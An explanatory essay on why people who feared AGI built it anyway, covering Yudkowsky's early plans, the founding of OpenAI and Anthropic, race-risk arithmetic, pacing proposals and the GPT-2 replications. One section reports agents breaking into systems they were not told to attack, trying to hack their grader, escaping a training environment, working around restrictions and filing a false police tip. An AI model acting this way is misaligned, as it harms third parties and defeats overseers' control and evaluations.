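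In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) accepts much of this history but thinks we can learn little about AGI from it. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for growing the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet.

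He guesses that a program with this core could learn to perform at a human level on about one consumer gaming chip. Once it did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work might make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the near future of AI, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

One objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he notes that it took a long time for anyone to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof arrived in November 2026 with the help of AI. The long wait fits his point that an idea can stay hidden even when everybody wants it, but AI's part in the proof makes it harder to agree with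 him that today's AI will be only one more research tool in the search for the next kind.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that programmers soon find out what a given generation of hardware can do. No engineer will get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. If intelligence works the same way, no code could have made old computers superintelligent. Byrnes also thinks that people quickly approach a given method's limit, but he concludes that if somebody finds a new method, they will soon reach its limit too, and that limit might be far beyond human ability. The Atari comparison doesn't rule this out, because we know roughly what a game engine requires but not what intelligence requires.

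Even if Byrnes is right, the early projects' computers were too slow for AGI. A gaming chip from 2025 can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the 2001 desktop. ASCI White would need about 14 years to match a year of training on that chip. The early projects could have succeeded only if intelligence needs far less computing than even Byrnes supposes. Yudkowsky has said that it does, but his own team was still planning how an AI might come to understand the number three, and nobody has built anything that supports his claim.

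### "I almost destroyed the world"

When Yudkowsky looked back on his old plans in late 2002, he was tempted to say that he had almost destroyed the world. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* warns against this description, which he thought would flatter him when his ego needed "a major punch to the stomach". The computing figures also suggest that he could not have built the AI, so he had not come close to destroying the world with it. The enthusiast for evolutionary algorithms who did describe himself this way probably never had the power to do it either.

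He had never had code to run, so he hadn't come close to doing any harm. He was tempted to leave it at that, but thought it would let him off too easily. He compared himself to someone excusing himself because a gun wasn't loaded, when he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it, put it to his head and pull the trigger.

Philosophers call the underlying problem moral luck. Suppose two drivers each look at their phones for five seconds on similar streets. A child runs out in front of one car and dies, while the other driver gets home safely. We blame the first driver more, but it is hard to say why, since both made the same choice and only chance put a child in front of one of them.

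The drivers were equally dangerous and equally reckless, but Yudkowsky's project was hardly dangerous at all. Suppose a builder thinks his project has a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence, when the true chance is one in a billion, and the available evidence suggests a 50% chance that such a system would kill everyone. The actual danger is one in two billion. But by his own estimate of success, the builder should think he is taking a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that 10% measures how reckless it is to continue.

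One could object that this makes people guilty of fantasies, since someone who sticks pins into a doll to kill a neighbour has a nasty intention but doesn't put the neighbour in danger. With hindsight, Yudkowsky's design looks more like the doll than the gun, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2001, because computers kept getting faster and good researchers disagreed about how hard intelligence was. He also deserves some credit for his precautions, since his 2001 milestones required the structure for Friendliness to be complete before the AI showed significant creativity in modelling itself. Their weakness was that he had designed them himself and, as he later admitted, had never really believed that they could fail.

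The essay also describes other builders who answered Yudkowsky's warnings with "I do not know it cannot work". He thought this got the burden of proof backwards. Someone who doesn't know where the landmines are can invent many clever reasons to take the next step, and their ignorance makes those reasons sound better. His rule was to stay put until he knew the ground was safe. This would be a bad rule for ordinary inventions, which people improve by watching them fail, but it makes more sense when one failure could kill everyone. It still depends on waiting being reasonably safe, which Yudkowsky had denied when he feared a nanotechnology war.

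His rule matters more when many people make the same choice. Suppose a thousand teams each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a superintelligence, and each superintelligence has an even chance of being fatal. Each team's risk is only one in two thousand. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one team causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If humanity survived, nearly all the teams could truthfully say they had never had working code.

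## Why did people who feared AGI found OpenAI and Anthropic, and how have their views moved?

When OpenAI opened in December 2015, both of its co-chairs had already said in public that AI might destroy humanity. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" (quoted in the *Superintelligence FAQ*). Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky, by contrast, became afraid after he had started building AI.

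### Three months in 2015

Altman's remark comes from *Machine intelligence*, a two-part essay he began publishing on his blog in February 2015. He thought a superintelligence was more likely to pursue some goal that needed resources people were using than to be evil, and that it would remove people much as we wash bacteria off our hands. He thought it was probably decades away, but called taking comfort from that "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He thought it might also solve many of humanity's problems, but didn't think this was "the default case".

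Altman wanted a new US agency to regulate the work by tracking companies' progress and requiring safeguards past a certain checkpoint. Developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Dario Amodei both read a draft, and Altman singled out Amodei for thanks.

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in The Tech Emails Files, an archive that includes exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The next month, Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in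 'AI Safety Research'*, reported a conference interview in which Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Altman's estimate of the danger hadn't fallen in those three months. He still promised to support regulation, but he now wanted to be one of the developers subject to it.

### The case for building it yourself

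The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one person decides.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how carefully they build it and what they do with it.
3. It is therefore better for a careful builder to get there first than a careless one.
4. A company at the frontier can also influence its rivals and governments in ways that an outsider can't.

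In 2015 the "somebody" was Google, which had bought Shane Legg's company DeepMind the year before. Musk had argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over other forms of intelligence. In February 2016 Musk wrote to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of building what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

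The founders still relied on the first step eight years later. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement on governing superintelligence, which The Decoder summarised. They justified building superintelligence partly by its benefits. They also thought that stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

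The main objection is that each new laboratory makes the others hurry. Suppose the existing laboratories' AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and a newcomer's only 10%. If the newcomer has a 20% chance of finishing first, its care lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 20, or four percentage points. But if the added competition raises the risk of every laboratory's AI by five points, the world is one point worse off. In general, the change in risk from joining the race is

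*s − w × (r − c)*

where s is the risk added by haste, w is the newcomer's chance of winning, r is the rivals' risk and c is the newcomer's. The newcomer's care helps only if it wins, but the haste does harm whoever wins.

The founders' history lends this objection some support. Legg helped start DeepMind to make a powerful AGI as safe as possible. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with DeepMind. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Each of them may have been right about the laboratory they distrusted, but the race grew from one well-funded competitor to at least five. Their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so w, the chance that a given laboratory wins, averages at most 20%.

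Amodei's reply depends on the fourth step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices spread because companies compete for the same staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have cited it. If this lowered the rivals' risk by two points in the example above, joining would be worthwhile as long as haste added less than 5.6 points, rather than less than four.

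He concedes that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. His evidence, from his own hiring, shows that rivals copy visible practices, which may not be the ones that matter most in an emergency. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, so nobody can use the formula to tell whether founding the company was a good idea.

### "It's totally OK to not share the science"

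OpenAI's first public plan was also to spread AI so widely that no one could monopolise it. Within a week of the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked this idea with a parable about a cheap nuclear device that anyone could build at home and that usually exploded if built wrongly. In the parable, the world's elites sent the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and both hemispheres were destroyed within a week. Spreading a technology protects people against a tyrant, but not against an accident that anyone could cause.

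Somebody sent Musk the article, and he forwarded it to his co-founders on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing helped with recruitment for now. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

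In the summer of 2017 they began discussing a for-profit company, because they expected AGI to need far more computing than donations could buy. Local News Matters reports that one proposal would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting after the others refused him absolute control, and that he thought Musk was going to hit him.

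That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that one purpose of OpenAI was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure might let Musk become the dictator. They admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because planning for success had seemed arrogant, and that they had kept quiet about control because they hoped to make money in two or three years. They compared their attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

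According to emails quoted in Fortune (2024), Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he thought had a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. He left the board in 2018. That December, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so its later success doesn't refute his forecast.

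Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. The court did not decide whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The founders expressed the same fear in private emails as they did in public, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing. But much of their worry was about who would control AGI, and each of them had a personal stake in that. Lawyers also chose these emails for a dispute over money and power, so the selection may make the founders look more preoccupied with both than they were.

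### Altman

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman explaining in 2017 that OpenAI was a non-profit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Later, he and his colleagues decided that it was safest to let many people use the technology, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes this change and quotes Jan Leike, who had led alignment work with Sutskever and complained on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

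Altman's blog post "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) is much calmer than his 2015 essay. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that so far it was less weird than he thought it should be. He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and they have. He still wanted the alignment problem solved before superintelligence became cheap and widespread, but he no longer warned of extinction. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when by default it plainly wouldn't be.

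During 2026 Altman warned mostly about concentrated power. In August he said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). On 30 November, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

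They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

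Altman's timeline has shortened a great deal. In 2015 he said that AI surpassing human intelligence was "probably still decades away", but he has since predicted it by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). His strategy has changed several times, and his latest proposal is close to the regulation he wanted before he co-founded OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether his estimate of the danger has changed, because he never gave a number in these statements. He sounded much less afraid in 2025 than in 2015, but by then he was running a company that needed customers and investors.

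OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to Associated Press (2026). Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, but his position and reputation depend on its success. A limit that applies to every laboratory would also harm OpenAI less than stopping alone.

### Musk

Musk funded safety research before funding OpenAI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks. He then put about $38 million into OpenAI.

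In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He registered xAI the same month and announced it in July. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build his own. Altman had reasoned the same way in May 2015, when the rival was Google rather than OpenAI.

Musk also wanted to make xAI's system safe by making it as curious as possible, because he thought a curious AI would find a world with people in it more interesting than one without them. But an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists do with fruit flies.

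His estimate of the danger has stayed high. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. When xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. That curiosity isn't part of the four steps, and it would be a reason to build AGI even if they were all false. He has mainly changed his strategy, from a non-profit that would share AI to his own company, which competes with it.

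### Sutskever

Sutskever made his most specific early forecast in an email to Musk and Brockman in July 2017. He expected that within three years robotics would be solved, AI would consistently win programming contests and prove a long-standing theorem, and chatbots would be convincing. He thought that in as little as four years there might be enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four more, which put the earliest date for AGI at about 2023 to 2025.

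His predictions were mostly right about the direction of progress, but several years too early. By July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, only the chatbots were close. AI has since won programming contests and proved famous theorems, but robotics is still unsolved.

In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive, a decision OpenAI's board reversed within days. He left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company planned to have no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that it wouldn't have to compete in the market.

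He partly gave up this plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, because people struggle to imagine a very powerful AI and need to see one. He also predicted that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful, which fits what happened in 2026. He thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

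Sutskever's timeline had therefore moved later, unlike Altman's. His view of the danger hadn't obviously changed, but he had moved towards OpenAI's existing strategy of gradual release. Money may also have influenced him, since gradual release suits his company, which investors had valued at $32 billion without a product, but the reason he gave doesn't depend on money.

### Amodei

Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping AI would speed up medicine, and soon realized that it would also bring serious risks. But he had already encountered the arguments about those risks by October 2013, when he was one of three sceptics who questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about MIRI's strategy.

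In 2016 he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats the danger as a set of engineering problems with ordinary machine learning. Its examples include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't cover vases, and a robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper turned old worries about superintelligence into experiments researchers could run on existing systems.

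Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2023 he told *Fortune* that he and his colleagues had strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing and that they would also need alignment work. A year later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of the Microsoft deal, and that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision when you could carry out your own.

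He has been more willing than Altman to give numerical estimates of the risk. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and in September 2025 he said 25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors by itself.

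His strategy changed that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he says two developments prompted this view. First, AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into systems they had not been told to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

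He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair point about experiments, but he also writes that more time for public debate is "surely a good thing", and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

Amodei still thinks AI can be built safely, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He considers halting development entirely infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it concluded that safety was impossible. He now expects serious damage sooner if nobody slows down, but he hasn't changed his mind that a careful company should build AI.

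He has a large financial interest in that conclusion, because stopping could destroy the company he co-founded, which is now publicly traded. In his January essay, he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", and Quartz pointed out that the essay also read as a positioning statement for Anthropic.

In November 2026, Amodei defended his view of human control after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report also cited his earlier remarks about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman, without naming Anthropic, said people should stay in charge. Amodei told *Newsweek* it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished an AI that drives a car from one that governs society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.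 Axios stood by its report.

### How slow is slow enough?

On 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. He said the company would use the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh.

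The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei proposed slowing to 50 km/h, but the only sane choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h. If six more generations of models were enough to reach an extremely dangerous level, as he imagines, a 14-day wait per generation would total 12 weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

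The longer total is close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But the wait applies only to the newest model, and researchers can keep using the previous one, so the real delay would be shorter.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risks very low would require many years of slowdown. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible while negotiating one, and restart only if the talks failed and China was determined to race. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long alignment will take. If alignment needs only another year or two, the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead.

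Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't think the company had promised anything that would ruin it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### What the companies report about their own systems

For most of the time since 2015, the founders based their beliefs about harm on arguments and small experiments. In 2026 they began to get evidence from their own products.

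Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Eurisko had cheated its scoring system too, but it couldn't reach anyone else's computer. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents escaped from its closed training environment.

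Anthropic published its own findings on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July one version had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In 2015 Altman had suggested cutting off network access as a safeguard for advanced AI.

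These incidents are evidence that current training can produce agents that break rules to finish a task. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would also require much greater abilities and a failure of every later safeguard. But they make it harder to believe that a capable AI will stay within its instructions just because careful people built it, since some happened at Anthropic.

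On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies if AI has sped up research by a set amount or if the company expects it to. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data five days earlier. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

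## What happened when students and volunteers copied OpenAI's language models?

Three years after Sutskever told Musk that it was fine not to share the science, OpenAI announced a language model that it would not publish in full. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, made his own copy in the spring of 2019 and planned to put it online, but changed his mind within a week. A year later he helped start a volunteer group that published much larger models. He now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

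### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Sutskever and Dario Amodei, introduced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write a page or so of coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

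OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive and fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. These are much smaller harms than the extinction Altman and Musk had warned about in 2015. OpenAI published only a small version of the model, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped that few would at first and that the field would have time to discuss what to do.

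In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing the models from smallest to largest and watching how people used each one before releasing the next. The smallest model had 124 million parameters. OpenAI followed it with a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

### A copy from Munich

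Leahy described his project in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. A Google programme for researchers lent him the computers for free, and he was surprised that it gave him more whenever he mentioned that he was short. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He had already published a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than any OpenAI had released by then. He said he would publish the full copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

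He gave his reasons in a second, much longer essay the same day, 6 June. He thought releasing the model would push people to deal with machine-written misinformation sooner. He also distrusted leaving the problem to automatic detectors, because people who rely on a detector have only moved their trust from their own judgement to a machine. He asked readers to argue with him and promised to read every reply.

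The copy turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum* of 13 June, Leahy compared the two models by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of ten predicts the next word, on average, as well as a random guess among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

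The copy did worse on all three tests than the best results before GPT-2, although some of the earlier models had trained on the same kind of text as the test. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had released in February. He had assumed it would match GPT-2 because he had similar hardware and code. He had also let his training and test texts mix, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and published samples from a half-trained version. He had rushed because, he wrote, "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on."

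### Why he kept it to himself

OpenAI got in touch almost immediately. Leahy talked for an hour with its policy director, Jack Clark, and two of GPT-2's main developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He liked them and learnt that they had debated the decision more than their announcement suggested, but he still planned to publish.

Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, and explained why on 13 June in an essay called "The Hacker Learns to Trust". He argued that somebody would one day build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. If they mocked people who delayed, or got ahead by publishing first, everyone would learn to skip the precautions. So he thought researchers should respect such concerns even when the concerns turned out to be wrong.

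This argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so the discovery that his copy was weak doesn't refute it. But if people had to defer to every concern, a company could stop rivals from copying its products just by saying it was worried. And if the worries keep proving groundless, people may stop listening before a serious one arises.

Respectful treatment from important people probably helped change his mind, as some readers suspected, but the most important people he met, at OpenAI, hadn't persuaded him. He said that learning his copy had failed initially made him more inclined to publish it, since most of the safety worries no longer applied, though some readers suspected that he held it back out of embarrassment. He called his decision not to publish mostly symbolic.

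*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, also attributes his change of mind to discussions with researchers. He mainly changed his view of what a builder should do. He still stood by most of his earlier essay, although he had become less sure of some of its arguments, so he reassessed the danger only slightly, if at all.

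### Two students who published theirs

Two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues said the students had no previous experience of language modelling, and estimated that the computing, which Google again provided, cost about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that it wasn't. They also thought large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models, so publishing one would help defenders.

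Their copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, which supports the first argument. Leahy's failure suggests that copying was a little harder than they made it sound. They had borrowed most of their code and settings from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, whereas Leahy had worked from OpenAI's paper and guessed at what it left out. Withholding GPT-2 therefore slowed an amateur only briefly. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

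The Brown team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer, but Leahy spoke with them for an hour after he announced a release date.

### Did the harm appear?

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found nobody writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted much of this talk and that the people involved didn't know much about machine learning. The talk had declined by the middle of May.

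This method could detect only careless amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments, and conceded that the well-funded groups would be very hard to observe. Most people also could not use the full model for nearly all of the nine months, so the absence of misuse in that period was only weak evidence about what a full release would do.

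OpenAI's partners had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because the next largest, which was already public, was almost as credible.

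OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector like this raises many false alarms when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts come from a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine's posts and 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts are by people. OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

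The feared harm did not appear on the expected scale, but that doesn't show whether the caution was justified at the time. Suppose OpenAI had estimated a 5% chance of serious harm from an immediate release and a 2% chance from a staged one. By that estimate, a staged release would cause no serious harm 98 times out of 100, whether or not the delay was worthwhile. OpenAI never gave a probability, so nobody can say how far wrong it was.

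Opinions of staged release differed even among those who copied it. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had used it for Grover, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that he applauded the intent but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Staged release also works only if the withheld model stays secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

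In June 2024, when he was at Anthropic, Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and less seriously than he had expected. He thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when few such organisations exist. Abuse spread once the tools became easy to use, and the most disruptive use so far, filler text written to make money, wasn't on their list. He also suspected that the slow release had backfired, because people made copies to prove OpenAI wrong.

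Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 by then. Clark estimated $250. At either price, no company could have kept the technology to itself for long.

Clark changed his mind in the less common direction, becoming wary of licences and worldwide pauses that rest on one confident forecast, partly because governments rarely give powers back. He still thought that governments should monitor what AI systems can do, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when a harm will arrive and how bad it will be. It is much weaker evidence about whether a more powerful system would be safe, since nobody had thought that GPT-2 could take over anything.

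### EleutherAI

In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online and at first wanted to copy GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to that 175-billion-parameter model but did not publish it. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, the group released the Pile, a large collection of training text, in December 2020, and then three families of models.

| Model | Largest version | Published |
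|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion parameters | March 2021 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | February 2022 |

GPT-J was the largest openly available model of its kind when it came out. Even GPT-NeoX had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

The group argued that publishing the models would help safety research. Studying how a model works inside requires the model itself, which companies that sell only a model's answers don't provide, and few universities could afford to train one. The governments and large companies best able to do harm could train their own, so publication would give them little.

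The argument is strong when applied to poor researchers and well-funded attackers, but it leaves out people with moderate programming skills, who could build a spam tool from a free model but couldn't train a model themselves. If Clark is right that abuse grows as tools get easier to use, these are the people to worry about. Open models also help anyone who wants to make AI more capable, not only those studying its safety.

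An episode from EleutherAI's own history shows how little a developer can foresee. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI published some image models that it believed could draw only the categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. Six days later, a programmer known as RiversHaveWings made them draw from written descriptions by pairing them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. EleutherAI describes this as a triumph, and nobody seems to have been harmed, but a developer relying on that limit for safety would have lost it in less than a week.

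Oddly, Leahy did this a year after arguing that researchers should respect one another's caution. He still cared about safety. In 2021 The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduced him as someone whose greatest interests included alignment. The two positions are consistent if he thought that copying a weaker version of something already on sale did little damage and helped safety researchers a lot. But he had made a similar argument for publishing his copy of GPT-2, before he decided that the precedent mattered more.

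### From open models to a ban

Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an alignment company, in March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX came out. The company had a policy of withholding research that might help others build dangerous AI, and cited this as a reason to trust Conjecture more than other laboratories.

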